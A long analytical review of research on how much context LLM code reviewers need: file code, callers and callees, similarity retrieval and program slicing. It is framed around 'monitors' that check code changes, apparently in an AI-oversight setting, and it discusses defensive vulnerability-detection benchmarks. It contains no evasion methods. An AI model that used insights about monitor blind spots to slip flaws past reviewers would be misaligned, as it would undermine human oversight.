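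The appendix suggests that the file code may also have displaced part of the diff. The program that assembles the prompts allots 400 to 800 tokens to the file code, yet the file prompt is only about 200 tokens longer than the diff prompt. If the file code took up even its minimum, the other parts of the prompt must have lost at least 200 tokens. Most likely the diff lost them, since it gets 800 to 1,200 tokens, while the summary and the pull request's details get only 200 each. Alternatively, the file code may often have fallen short of its minimum, because the program drops a piece of code that doesn't fit instead of shortening it. In that case, many of the file prompts contained little file code. The paper doesn't address the question, but Kumar has published the prompts, so readers can check by counting the tokens in each part.

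Losing part of the diff could make the monitor miss more flaws. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) shortened the inputs of a task in which a model must find one exchange in a long conversation. With a quarter of the text left, Claude Opus's score fell by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the text was cut without regard to content, but by only 0.060 when the cut spared the exchange it had to find. Still, a shorter diff should also have reduced detection of direct issues more than it did, so displacement is unlikely to explain the whole drop either.

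Often, even the diff prompt could not have contained the whole diff. The program includes at most four files, while the median pull request in the benchmark changes six. The median pull request also adds 158 lines and removes 22, which is about 1,800 tokens at ten tokens a line, and the limit is 1,200. A model could match a comment on an omitted file only by luck. Kumar's "diff only" prompt is therefore often a partial diff with a summary, which partly explains the low recall.

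The version of the file code may matter more than its length. The program always takes this code from before the change. For the spending-limit function, the file prompt would show the old code, in which a missing limit still raises an error, below a diff that removes the error. A reviewer could easily mix up the two, especially when the fault lies in how new code fits with old. This would explain why the loss is concentrated in contextual issues, though Kumar did not test it. Printing the new version of the function instead would be a simple test.

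All three prompts also include the difficulty label at the top, which identifies the type of issue in the pull request. Kumar derived that label from the human comments, so it hints at where the answer is. This might be why Sonnet scored higher on contextual issues (0.22) than on direct ones (0.18) when it had no file code. If the label led Sonnet to guess about the surrounding code, and including the real code then reduced such guesses, its score would fall even though its review had become more careful. With 40 pull requests per group and no margins of error for the groups, chance could also have produced part of the gap.

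The agreement among the eight models does not settle this, since they all read the same prompts and a flaw in the prompts would affect them all. Prompt wording also affects scores. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a system of agents that challenge each other's findings scored an F1 of 0.457 with one set of prompts and 0.533 with another on 100 diffs from the benchmark. F1 is not comparable with Kumar's score. The safest conclusion is that these particular file prompts were worse than these diff prompts, which does not establish a general rule against showing a reviewer the file.

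### Length with the evidence held fixed

The belief that extra text weakens a model's attention is older than this benchmark. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which Kumar cites, found that models of the time were more likely to overlook information in the middle of a long input than at either end. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as inputs got longer, even on simple tasks. Chroma makes search software for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in short inputs.

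Testing whether length itself hurts performance requires adding only irrelevant text while keeping the question and the information needed to answer it the same. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) did this with arithmetic, exam questions and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For each programming problem, the model received the description of a function, then up to 30,000 tokens of filler, then the instruction to write the function.

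The filler was essays, blank spaces or, for two small open models, masked text. Masking stops the model from attending to the filler, so only the distance between the description and the instruction changes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without filler and the change in percentage points when filler is added.

| Model | Filler | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
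|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | masked | 57.3 | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | masked | 34.8 | −8.5 | −10.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | spaces | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | spaces | 86.0 | −11.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

Llama lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. GPT-4o solved only five fewer of the 164 problems, and only at the greatest length. Gemini did worst with the least filler, which would be unexpected if length were the cause. Claude's figures for programming are identical to those for an arithmetic task, probably because of a copying error, so they are best left out. On multiple-choice questions with four options, Claude's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so Claude had probably stopped giving valid answers, which is a different failure from reasoning badly.

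In a separate test, the small models could still repeat the problem word for word in most cases, at least up to 15,000 tokens. Du and colleagues conclude that longer input makes a model worse at using information even when the model can find it. They also found a simple remedy, which is to have the model first copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from the copy alone. This raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler from 35.5% to 66.7%.

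*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes the conclusion and the use of masking to isolate length. It tested five open models, even smaller than Llama and Mistral, on finding a fact in a text. With neutral filler, four stayed between 97% and 100% accuracy up to 4,000 tokens, and one did so up to 32,000. Accuracy dropped when the added text competed with the evidence for the model's attention. The amount of attention the evidence kept explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the losses, compared with 2% to 8% for length.

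The two results may differ because one task is to find a fact and the others involve working something out. *LEAPS* (2026) compared similar abilities as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Models' recall of facts stayed fairly stable, but they got steadily worse at state tracking, which means following how something changes through a text. A reviewer that traces a value through a program is doing something closer to state tracking than to recall.

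Competition from irrelevant text matters in short prompts too. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put between one and 300 tokens of irrelevant text before a factual question. This lowered the model's score for the correct answer, but the drop levelled off at about 50 tokens. The size of the drop depended on the text's topic, not its position. This suggests that 200 tokens of misleading code could well harm a review, and that another 200 might do little further harm. By contrast, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) more than doubled the length of its inputs with repeated sentences about grass, sky and sun, and success rates barely changed.

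*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded prompts on Korean spelling with irrelevant text to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, about the size of Kumar's prompts. Some models handled all the padding well, while others lost a lot of accuracy when it was in English.

### Added code

In a code review, the most likely distraction is other code. In *Trace Gadgets*, Mächtle, Loose and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of a short function surrounded by more and more unrelated functions, and repeated this with 100 target functions. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o barely fell. Phi-4, a small open model, started with the highest accuracy, over 70%, but fell to around 10%. The target function never interacted with the others, so the test leaves out much of what makes a real program hard to follow.

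Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, tested a task closer to a monitor's. They placed each of 15 real vulnerabilities at different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters (roughly 1,000 to 6,000 tokens), filling the rest with other functions from the same project. Six models, the newest of them GPT-4o, found fewer vulnerabilities as the files grew, but position had a stronger effect than size. In the largest files, the models tended to miss vulnerabilities near the end, and their wrong guesses clustered near the beginning. In Kumar's prompts the diff appears to come before the added code, so this effect probably would not have made a model miss flaws in the diff.

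Sovrano and colleagues also split 794 vulnerable files into chunks and had the models check each chunk separately. With the best chunk size for each model, recall rose by 37% on average. GPT-4o's recall on cross-site scripting, a common flaw in websites, rose from 30.9% to 40.7% with chunks of 500 characters, shorter than an average function. False positives also rose, as expected when the model has many more chances to report something.

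Extra code can also supply information the model needs. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), models predicted a program's output from either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of retrieved code. With the larger amount, Qwen-2.5-14B improved from 36.0% to 40.3%, but its code-specialised version fell from 40.4% to 37.8%.

Some of the largest drops in performance on long code inputs are weak evidence about the effect of length. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, gave models 64,000-token prompts that always included the files they needed. GPT-5-nano fixed none of the bugs, though it had fixed up to 31% as an agent. But an agent can also run code and try again, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prompt size. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of at least 0.657 when reviewing diffs of up to 50 lines and at most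 0.070 on longer ones. But the diffs in real pull requests were about 20 times as large as the synthetic ones, and Haiku's F1 was 0.066 on the real set and 0.847 on the synthetic set. The drop may therefore come from real changes being messier, or from the difficulty of matching real reviewers' comments.

### Newer models tolerate much longer inputs

Most of the models that lost accuracy at a few thousand tokens are small or date from 2024 or earlier. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded visual puzzles with unsolved puzzles of the same kind, raising the input from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference that could be chance. The puzzles were not code, but if a model loses so little accuracy with several hundred thousand extra tokens, the length of one ordinary source file is unlikely to hurt a current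 reviewer. The kind of filler may not matter much either. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight recent models on questions about citations between scientific papers and found that the type of distracting text, such as code or essays, made no reliable difference.

Tasks with many dependent steps remain hard. In *WitnessGym* (2026), coding agents had to write a test that exposes a known kind of bug, a negated condition. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases when little code ran before the bug and in 52% when a lot did. The longer cases also required the agent to reconstruct more intermediate values, so length and difficulty rose together.

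*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the effect of context length from that of the number of steps for agents that make a series of dependent decisions. Success fell as the number of steps grew. Padding the context did not make the decline steeper, but compressing the context did. Trimming an agent's input to keep it focused may therefore make the agent less reliable.

The questions in *GraphNIAH* also require many steps. Some ask whether a chain of citations connects two papers, and the input contains every link the model needs. When the chain ran through 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Tran and Saparov infer that models often stop searching before they reach the answer. If the same happens with chains of function calls, a reviewer could have all the relevant code in its prompt and still report that the change is sound.

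## Showing the functions that call or are called by the changed code

libgit2 is a C library that other programs use to work with Git, the version-control system. In versions before 0.25.1, an empty packet in the data it received could crash the program. The flaw has the number CVE-2016-10129 in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, and it involves two functions in different files. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) use it in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* to show why a reviewer may need to see both. In simplified form:

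```
/* smart_pkt.c, in git_pkt_parse_line */
if (the packet is empty) {
    *head = NULL;
    return 0;
}

/* smart_protocol.c, in add_push_report_sideband_pkt */
error = git_pkt_parse_line(&pkt, ...);
if (error < 0) goto done;
if (pkt->type == GIT_PKT_ERR) ...
```

The first function reads a packet and passes it back through `head`. If the packet is empty, it passes back NULL, a pointer to nothing, and returns 0, which means success. The second function checks for an error, finds none and reads the packet's type, which crashes the program if the pointer is NULL. Neither function is clearly wrong by itself, since the first is sensible as long as every caller checks for NULL, and the second would be safe if success always came with a packet.

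Which code the reviewer needs depends on which function changed. If a diff adds the empty-packet branch, the reviewer needs the caller, where the damage appears, as in the spending-limit example. If it adds the second function, the reviewer needs the callee. *VULPO* (2025) describes an example of the second case, CVE-2025-21982, where a function calls the Linux kernel's `devm_kasprintf` and uses the result without checking it. The result can be NULL because a function that `devm_kasprintf` calls returns NULL when memory runs out, but the signature of `devm_kasprintf` doesn't show this. Qwen3-4B, a small model, consistently judged such code safe when it saw only the calling function. The callee's code gave it the information it needed to spot the missing check. A larger model may remember how a standard kernel function behaves, but it would still need to see the callee if that were a company's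 private code.

### How many vulnerabilities span functions

In *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 769 vulnerabilities from 53 open-source products written in C and C++. For each one they identified the lines the fix changed and the statement where the program first goes wrong. In 24.3% of cases these are in different functions. In 18.1% of all cases the program goes wrong in a function that the faulty one calls, directly or through others, and in the remaining 6.2% it goes wrong only after the faulty function has returned.

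The path from the fix to the failure included 2.8 functions on average, counting both ends, so a direct call counts as two. The average was 3.5 when the failure came after the faulty function had returned and 2.6 when it came in something the function called. A tool that adds only direct callers and callees will therefore often leave out the function where the failure occurs, especially for changes like the one to the spending limit, where the harm occurs further up the chain of callers.

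The 24.3% depends on where the maintainers put the fix, so it only approximates the share of flaws for which a reviewer needs other functions. If they repair libgit2 by making the parser report an error, the fix and the crash are in different functions, but if they add a check for NULL just before the crash, the same flaw counts as confined to one function. The `devm_kasprintf` flaw would also count as confined to one function, although the reviewer needs to see the callee to recognise it. Conversely, a reviewer can recognise some flaws from the faulty function alone, even though the program fails elsewhere.

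### Adding direct callers and callees

Lira and colleagues tested whether models use the code of callers and callees. They took 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python from a public dataset and asked four inexpensive models whether the function at fault was vulnerable. Each model saw the function alone, with its direct callees, or with its direct callers. It had to explain its reasoning and then answer 1 for vulnerable or 0 for not.

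The software found callees for 237 of the 451 functions. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 73.8% of those 237 when given the functions alone and 54.0% when also given their callees. It flagged 75.6% of all 451 when given them alone, but that rate isn't directly comparable with the 54.0% because the samples differ. For every model, the next table compares the two rates on the same functions.

| Model | Added code | Functions | Flagged alone | Flagged with added code | Newly missed | Newly flagged |
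|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | callees | 237 | 73.8% | 54.0% | 52 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | callers | 221 | 70.6% | 69.2% | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini | callees | 222 | 89.6% | 84.2% | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | callers | 213 | 87.8% | 77.0% | 30 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | callees | 157 | 100.0% | 95.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | callers | 140 | 99.3% | 96.4% | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | callees | 237 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5 | 2 |
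| Claude Haiku 4.5 | callers | 221 | 96.8% | 97.7% | 5 | 7 |

The last two columns follow from the results of McNemar's test, which looks only at the functions on which the model changed its answer. If *b* is the number newly missed and *c* the number newly flagged, the test statistic is

```
χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)
```

For GPT-4.1 Mini with callees this is 46² / 57 = 37.1, far more than chance would produce. After correction for the number of tests, the only other significant change from the function alone was GPT-5 Mini's fall with callers. GPT-4.1 Mini's overall score hardly moved with callers, but its answer changed on 39 functions, so the added code did affect its answers.

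Claude's results barely changed, and Gemini's appeared to barely change either. But Lira and colleagues discarded answers that did not follow the required format, and Gemini seems to have produced many of these. With callees, the results include 237 functions for Claude but only 170 for Gemini, although both should have received the same prompts. With callers, they include 221 for Claude and 149 for Gemini. The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may be one cause. If an operator counted every missing answer as a missed flaw, Gemini's recall would be 89% on functions alone, 68% with callees and 65% with callers.

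The average prompt for C code grew from 2,367 tokens to 4,785 with callees and 4,586 with callers. At Claude Haiku's price of one dollar per million input tokens, including callees costs about a quarter of a cent more per function. The software found no callees for nearly half of the functions and no callers for about half, which may be a bigger practical problem than the cost.

### Every function in the test was vulnerable

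Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answers "vulnerable" would score 100% and have a perfect F1, since it could not flag any function wrongly. The paper recommends Gemini for C code because its F1 was at least 0.978, but that score is little evidence of how well Gemini recognises a vulnerability.

For the same reason, the drop in GPT-4.1 Mini's score could mean that adding the callees made the model either better or worse at telling vulnerable code from sound code. Suppose it would have flagged 70% of sound functions when given them alone. If adding the callees lowered that to 30%, the model would have become much better at telling the two apart, even though it flagged fewer vulnerable functions. If it still flagged 70%, it would have become worse. Lira and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the added code, but their data fit either case.

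Readiness to flag code may play a large part. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the full-size GPT-4.1 single functions from PrimeVul, a dataset with equal numbers of vulnerable and sound functions. The model flagged 83.3% of the vulnerable functions, but its accuracy was only 51.9%, so it also flagged about 80% of the sound ones.

Another limitation is that Lira and colleagues selected functions because they had callers or callees, not because their flaws depended on them. Most of the flaws probably lie within one function, if the 2024 count is any guide. The models' explanations support this. A human assessor checked Claude's explanations for 251 functions it had seen without callers or callees, and found the type, location and cause of the flaw correct in 243 cases. Claude was evidently not just answering "vulnerable" every time, though it may have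 known some of these published flaws from its training data. Either way, adding the callers and callees could improve its results very little.

### Telling vulnerable code from fixed code

A stricter test also requires the model to recognize the fixed code as safe. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025) introduce such a test, JitVul, in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*. It contains 879 vulnerable functions, each paired with its fixed version. The model gets a pair right only if it labels the first version vulnerable and the second one safe.

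GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judged the functions under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the function. In the second, they also saw the five callers and callees whose wording was most similar to it. In the third, they worked as agents that could request callers, callees and definitions as needed. Each condition used four prompts, with or without worked examples and with or without an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the share of correct pairs, averaged over the four prompts.

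| Input | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| Five similar callers and callees | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| Agent | 16.0% | 18.6% |

With the basic prompt and no added code, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66.0% but got only 1.0% of pairs right. Always answering "vulnerable" would give an F1 of 66.7% and no correct pairs, so GPT-4o was doing almost exactly that. Adding the similar callers and callees left the share of correct pairs at 1.0%. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, with no added code, raised the share to 15.0%. The agent got 17.6% with the basic prompt, so the instruction achieved most of the agent's improvement without showing GPT-4o any other functions.

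Yildiz and colleagues conclude that agents are better at distinguishing the two versions. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, since tossing a coin for each version would get 25% of pairs right, which is more than any method achieved. A coin would also get 25% of pairs exactly backwards, calling the vulnerable version safe and the fixed one vulnerable. Pairs where both versions get the same answer always contribute one right answer and one wrong one, so

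```
accuracy = 50% + (correct pairs − reversed pairs) / 2
```

The share of reversed pairs typically rose with the share of correct ones, and precision stayed near 50% for every method. On a balanced test, that means a model flags fixed functions about as often as vulnerable ones. The agents gave different answers to the two versions more often, but it is not clear that they did so in the right direction much more often.

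JitVul's task may also be harder than a monitor's, because the model sees only one version of a function and has to decide whether anything in it is wrong, while a monitor sees what changed. In the libgit2 example, a monitor that saw a diff adding the empty-packet branch would have a reason to check how callers handle NULL. JitVul does not test whether a model can use such a clue.

### Selecting and summarising the related functions

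Direct callers and callees can contain a lot of code unrelated to the flaw. Li, Zhang and colleagues built CPRVul to try to filter it out. The system collects a function's callers, callees and global variables (values that many functions share). GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each, noting, for instance, that a callee copies memory without checking the size. It then ranks the profiles by relevance and keeps the highest-ranked ones that fit.

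One of their examples is a fault in the database MariaDB, CVE-2021-46666. A function that reports whether an expression is constant always returned `true`, and the fix made it check whether the expression uses any tables. Nothing in the function shows why this matters for security. The query planner relies on the function's result, and a wrong result can crash the database.

Li, Zhang and colleagues first compared raw and selected context by training two small, older models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, to label functions as vulnerable or not. The table gives accuracy on three balanced datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

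| Model | Dataset | Function alone | Raw related code | Selected profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | PrimeVul | 53.2% | 52.5% | 52.1% |
| CodeBERT | TitanVul | 54.4% | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| CodeBERT | CleanVul | 55.7% | 52.5% | 52.6% |
| UniXcoder | PrimeVul | 56.7% | 54.2% | 55.3% |
| UniXcoder | TitanVul | 63.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| UniXcoder | CleanVul | 58.2% | 55.2% | 54.8% |

Both kinds of context lowered accuracy every time, by 0.5 to 3.5 points, and selected context did no better overall than raw code. These models read at most 1,024 tokens, including the function itself, which often left little room for context. The results are stronger evidence about small classifiers than about a current monitor.

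CodeBERT's results on PrimeVul also show that a test with only vulnerable functions can be misleading. Raw context raised CodeBERT's recall from 63.0% to 72.9%, and selected context lowered it to 27.2%. The share of sound functions it flagged moved in the same way, from about 57% to 68% with raw context and 23% with selected context, and its accuracy stayed within about a point. A test like that of Lira and colleagues would have shown only the changes in recall, making raw context look clearly helpful and selected context very harmful.

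The full CPRVul system did much better, with an accuracy of 67.8% on PrimeVul, 73.8% on TitanVul and 64.9% on CleanVul. It uses Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which Li, Zhang and colleagues trained on written explanations of why functions were vulnerable or safe. GPT-4.1 wrote these explanations using the fix and the description of the vulnerability. During testing, the trained model received only the function and the selected profiles.

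Most of the gain came from the training. Without the explanations, accuracy fell to between 52.4% and 52.5% on all three datasets, even with the selected profiles. Without the profiling and selection, it fell by only 1.6 to 2.4 points. The paper does not make clear whether the model then received raw related code or none at all, so this smaller drop could measure the benefit of selection or of having any context. The benefit may also be concentrated in certain flaws. On 48 PrimeVul functions with access-control flaws, where the relevant check is often in a caller, CPRVul reached 79.2% accuracy and UniXcoder 52.1%, but the two differ in model and training as well as context.

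### Short summaries of what callees do

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of summary in *Context-Enhanced Vulnerability Detection Based on Large Language Model*. Their tool, PacVD, follows a function's callees several calls deep and records only how they use basic operations, such as allocating and freeing memory. In CVE-2015-8962, a flaw in Linux, one callee frees a block of memory and a second then tries to free part of it again. The first free happens four calls below the first callee, so a reviewer shown only the direct callees would not see it. PacVD's summary shows that the first callee always frees memory and the second sometimes does, and more detailed versions add the conditions or the variables involved.

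The tool also has to trace a kind of call that call graphs often miss. The last function in that chain calls whichever function the program has stored in `pool->free`, and software that reads the code without running it can't always work out which one that will be.

Yang, Xu and colleagues report that the summaries improved F1 for every model, with a best score of 69.1%. However, the test samples differed between conditions. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 44% of the functions were vulnerable in the test without summaries and about 54% in the test that produced the best score. Labelling every function vulnerable would have given an F1 of about 61% on the first test and about 70% on the second, slightly better than the best reported result.

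The same figures also show how many sound functions each model flagged, which is a fairer basis for comparison. The table uses the prompt and summary type that gave each model its best F1.

| Model | Input | Vulnerable functions flagged | Sound functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | function alone | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | raw callees | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | summaries | 97% | 97% |
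| GPT-4o | function alone | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | raw callees | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | summaries | 99% | 100% |
| CodeLlama 34B | function alone | 75% | 75% |
| CodeLlama 34B | raw callees | 40% | 20% |
| CodeLlama 34B | summaries | 71% | 46% |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o flagged nearly everything, regardless of the context provided. CodeLlama could not distinguish vulnerable functions from sound ones without context, but could to some extent when given either the raw code of the callees or summaries of them. It flagged far fewer functions with the raw code, and kept most of its recall with the summaries. This is the best sign in these studies that information about callees can help a model distinguish vulnerable code from sound code. The result needs to be replicated, because it comes from one older model on small, differing samples, with the prompt and summary chosen after the fact.

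### Which functions to point out

A model can also choose the related functions itself. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) had GPT-5-mini try to fix 500 reported bugs in Python projects. Some prompts listed functions that a call graph connected to the faulty code, and others listed functions that a model had picked as relevant. The model's picks led to more repairs in 11 of 15 settings, fewer in three and the same number in one. The settings differed in which files and lines the prompt also included.

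Averaged over the 15 settings, GPT-5-mini fixed 60.1% of the bugs with the model's picks and 59.5% with the call graph. Listing only the functions that needed fixing gave 59.9%, so the call graph did not help on average. The prompts already contained the full text of the files, so these lists mostly directed the model's attention to code already in the prompt.

Repair is also a different task from review. GPT-5-mini had a description of the bug and the true location of the fault, and the model that picked the functions had the description too. A reviewer has neither, so it must suspect that something is wrong before it can judge which other functions are relevant. The result is a reason to test model-picked context in review, but it does not show that such context would help a reviewer find more flaws.

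### A call graph for agents

Most of the models in these tests are small or old. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested a stronger one in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, which had agents look for unpublished vulnerabilities in a production system written in TypeScript. The agents received either a minimal prompt or a detailed one with a call graph and notes on where outside data enters the program and where it could do harm. The score counted the vulnerabilities that survived a check by the same model, weighted by severity.

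| Model | Change in score with detailed prompt and call graph |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 | +36% |
| Composer 2.5 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | +2% |

The weaker models gained most, whereas in the test by Lira and colleagues the weaker models lost most. These results are compatible because the tests differed in almost every other way. Lira and colleagues pasted whole functions into a prompt that asked for a yes-or-no answer, while Galea Curmi and Wilde gave agents a call graph to guide their search. The detailed prompt also listed types of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false reports. It improved all four models even without the call graph, so the percentages in the table overstate the graph's contribution.

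GPT-5.5 may have gained so little because it could already work out the connections from the files. But it made fewer false reports with the detailed prompt and call graph, which could matter more than catching a few more flaws when a monitor has to check thousands of sound changes.

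## Retrieving nearby code, past changes and discussion

A call graph shows a reviewer only callers and callees. Human reviewers also look at how the project solves the same problem elsewhere, what the author meant to achieve and what colleagues said about similar changes. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of surrounding code on 1,438 hunks from 54 open-source Go projects. Each hunk had at most 20 lines and at least one comment from a human reviewer. A single model, DeepSeek-V3, reviewed every hunk three times under each condition.

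### Three kinds of surrounding code

The neighbouring code is the whole function around the hunk, or a window of up to 50 lines if the hunk isn't inside a function. Sun and colleagues take it from the version after the change and leave the diff's plus and minus signs in place.

The tool finds definitions and uses through a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump from a name to its definition. For every name on the changed lines, the tool looks up the definition, the type and the places that use the name, then copies the code it finds there. One hunk from the OpenTelemetry project added a validity check before a call to `addLink`. The human reviewer wanted the check inside `addLink` itself, and the model tended to miss this point unless it had the code of that function.

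Similar code comes from the other files that the same commit changes, not from the project's history. The tool cuts these files into blocks of about 20 lines and scores each block against the lines that the hunk adds:

```
score(block) = sum, over the added lines t, of
               w(t) × (highest similarity between t and any line in the block)
```

The similarity of two lines is the cosine between their word vectors, which, like BM25, give more weight to rare words. The weights *w* add up to 1 and are larger for lines with distinctive content. Only the best match for each added line counts, so a single line can give a block a high score. The five highest-scoring blocks go into the prompt.

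A hunk from Google's `knative-gcp` shows how retrieved code can help a model review a change. A new test function called `EventsV1alpha1()`, and the human reviewer asked whether it should be V1beta1. Nothing in the hunk suggests this, but another file in the commit, which creates the objects that the new function deletes, calls `EventsV1beta1()`. With that block in the prompt, the model brought up the version number in its second comment. The method relies on files that the author of the change has just edited, which is a drawback if the author is under suspicion.

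### What RefineEM measures

Sun and colleagues test each comment by having CodeReviewer, a small model from 2022, rewrite the hunk as the comment suggests, instead of asking a judge model whether the comment is right. RefineEM ("EM" for exact match) is the percentage of cases in which at least one comment on the list leads to exactly the code that the human programmer ended up with.

The human reviewers' comments score only 36.09% on RefineEM, which is the practical ceiling, because CodeReviewer often fails to turn good advice into the right edit. Wrong comments are not penalized, and a longer list has more chances of a hit. A hit may also concern something minor, such as a constant whose name breaks a Go convention. RefineEM therefore measures how often the model asks for the same edit as a person would, rather than recall of serious flaws.

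| Added code | Lines added | Comments per hunk | RefineEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.83% |
| Random blocks from the same commit | 149 | 3.9 | 23.04% |
| Neighbouring code | 67 | 3.7 | 23.62% |
| Definitions and uses | 81 | 3.7 | 23.71% |
| Similar code | 83 | 3.9 | 23.99% |
| Neighbouring + definitions and uses | 135 | 3.9 | 24.90% |
| Neighbouring + similar | 149 | 4.1 | 25.59% |
| Definitions and uses + similar | 163 | 4.0 | 24.18% |
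| All three | 216 | 4.3 | 24.87% |

Adding each kind of code raised the score by about two points, and the best pair raised it by 3.76. Some of this gain comes from writing more comments. Adding only random blocks raised the score by 1.21 points, about a third of the best pair's gain, and produced 0.8 more comments per hunk.

The paper's ablation study, which removes one component of the system at a time, gives a better check on the effect of extra comments. When the model reviewed each hunk twice without added code and Sun and colleagues pooled the two lists, they got 353 hits, compared with 314 from one review. Pooling one review that used the best pair of contexts with one that used none gave 403. With two reviews in each case, the added code yielded 50 more hits, or 3.5 points. This is a clearer benefit than BM25 or embeddings gave in *AACR-Bench*.

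Sun and colleagues advise against adding all three kinds of context because doing so scored lower than the best pair. But the gap is only ten hits in 1,438, and with shorter instructions, adding all three did best. More importantly, the instructions affected how much some kinds helped by themselves. With the full instructions, which list types of defect to look for, adding definitions and uses raised the score by 1.88 points and adding similar code raised it by 2.16. With the short instructions, neither helped by itself, though neighbouring code still raised the score by 1.48 points.

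### A list of issues or only the main one

All the scores in the table come from prompting for every potential issue. When Sun and colleagues asked for only the most important issue, the model scored 17.15% without added code, and the best pair of contexts raised this by just 1.16 points.

Much of the difference comes from how the model ranked its comments. With the best pair, its full lists produced 368 hits, but only about 273 of those came from first-place comments. Those 273 hits cover 19.0% of cases, hardly more than the 18.3% the model reached when it saw the same code and was asked for one issue. The added code helped the model notice more of what people care about, but the model often ranked those findings second or third, as it did with the version number in `knative-gcp`. When a reviewer may write only one comment, a new finding counts only if it ranks first, and it then replaces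 the comment the model would otherwise have made.

Part of the gap also arises because context lengthened the lists from 3.1 to 4.1 comments, which can't happen when there is only a single comment. Going by the result for random blocks, this could account for about one of the 2.6 points between the two gains.

A monitor that returns a yes or no, or one suspicion score, has to compress its findings even further than a reviewer that names one issue. This may be one reason adding callers and callees helped so little in tests that asked whether a function was vulnerable. The drawback of a list is that someone has to read it, and the Go study doesn't measure false alarms.

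Seeing more code can also make a model drop a correct finding. In a hunk from Dolt, a database, the human reviewer pointed out that the revised test should still check for an error. The model listed this point first when it saw only the hunk. When it also saw neighbouring and similar code, it wrote four comments that only justified the change. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a review made without context and merging its comments with the others. Merging raised RefineEM to 28.00% but lengthened the lists to 7.2 comments.

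They then cut the merged lists to 3.4 comments without losing a hit. Their filter discards any comment that leads CodeReviewer to change nothing, or to make the same edit as a higher-ranked comment. CodeReviewer also does the scoring, so such comments could hardly have added a hit. In a monitor, this filter could throw away a correct warning because a small model failed to act on it.

### Slicing the code by what the change depends on

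Retrieval by similarity can miss the code that determines what a changed line does. Program slicing uses the program's structure to find that code. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a slicing system for the C++ code behind the recommendation service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with nearly 400 million daily users.

The system copies the repository as it stands with the change applied and parses it into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code. It then takes each continuous run of changed lines and expands it in one of four ways:

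- Original Diff shows the changed lines.
- Parent Function shows the smallest function that contains them.
- Left Flow traces each variable that the change writes to back through the function, and keeps the statements and conditions that affect its value.
- Full Flow also traces the values that the change reads, and adds the signatures (names, inputs and output types) of the functions it calls.

Suppose a change adds the last two lines here:

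```
 int count = items.size();
 log("loading feed");
 if (premium) count = limit;
+count = count - 1;
+last = items[count];
```

Left Flow keeps the first and third lines, because they set `count`, and drops the log message. The reviewer can now see that an empty list leads to position −1, which is outside the list. Full Flow would also look for the code that fills `items`. Neither would show enough to confirm the spending-limit fault or the `devm_kasprintf` fault.

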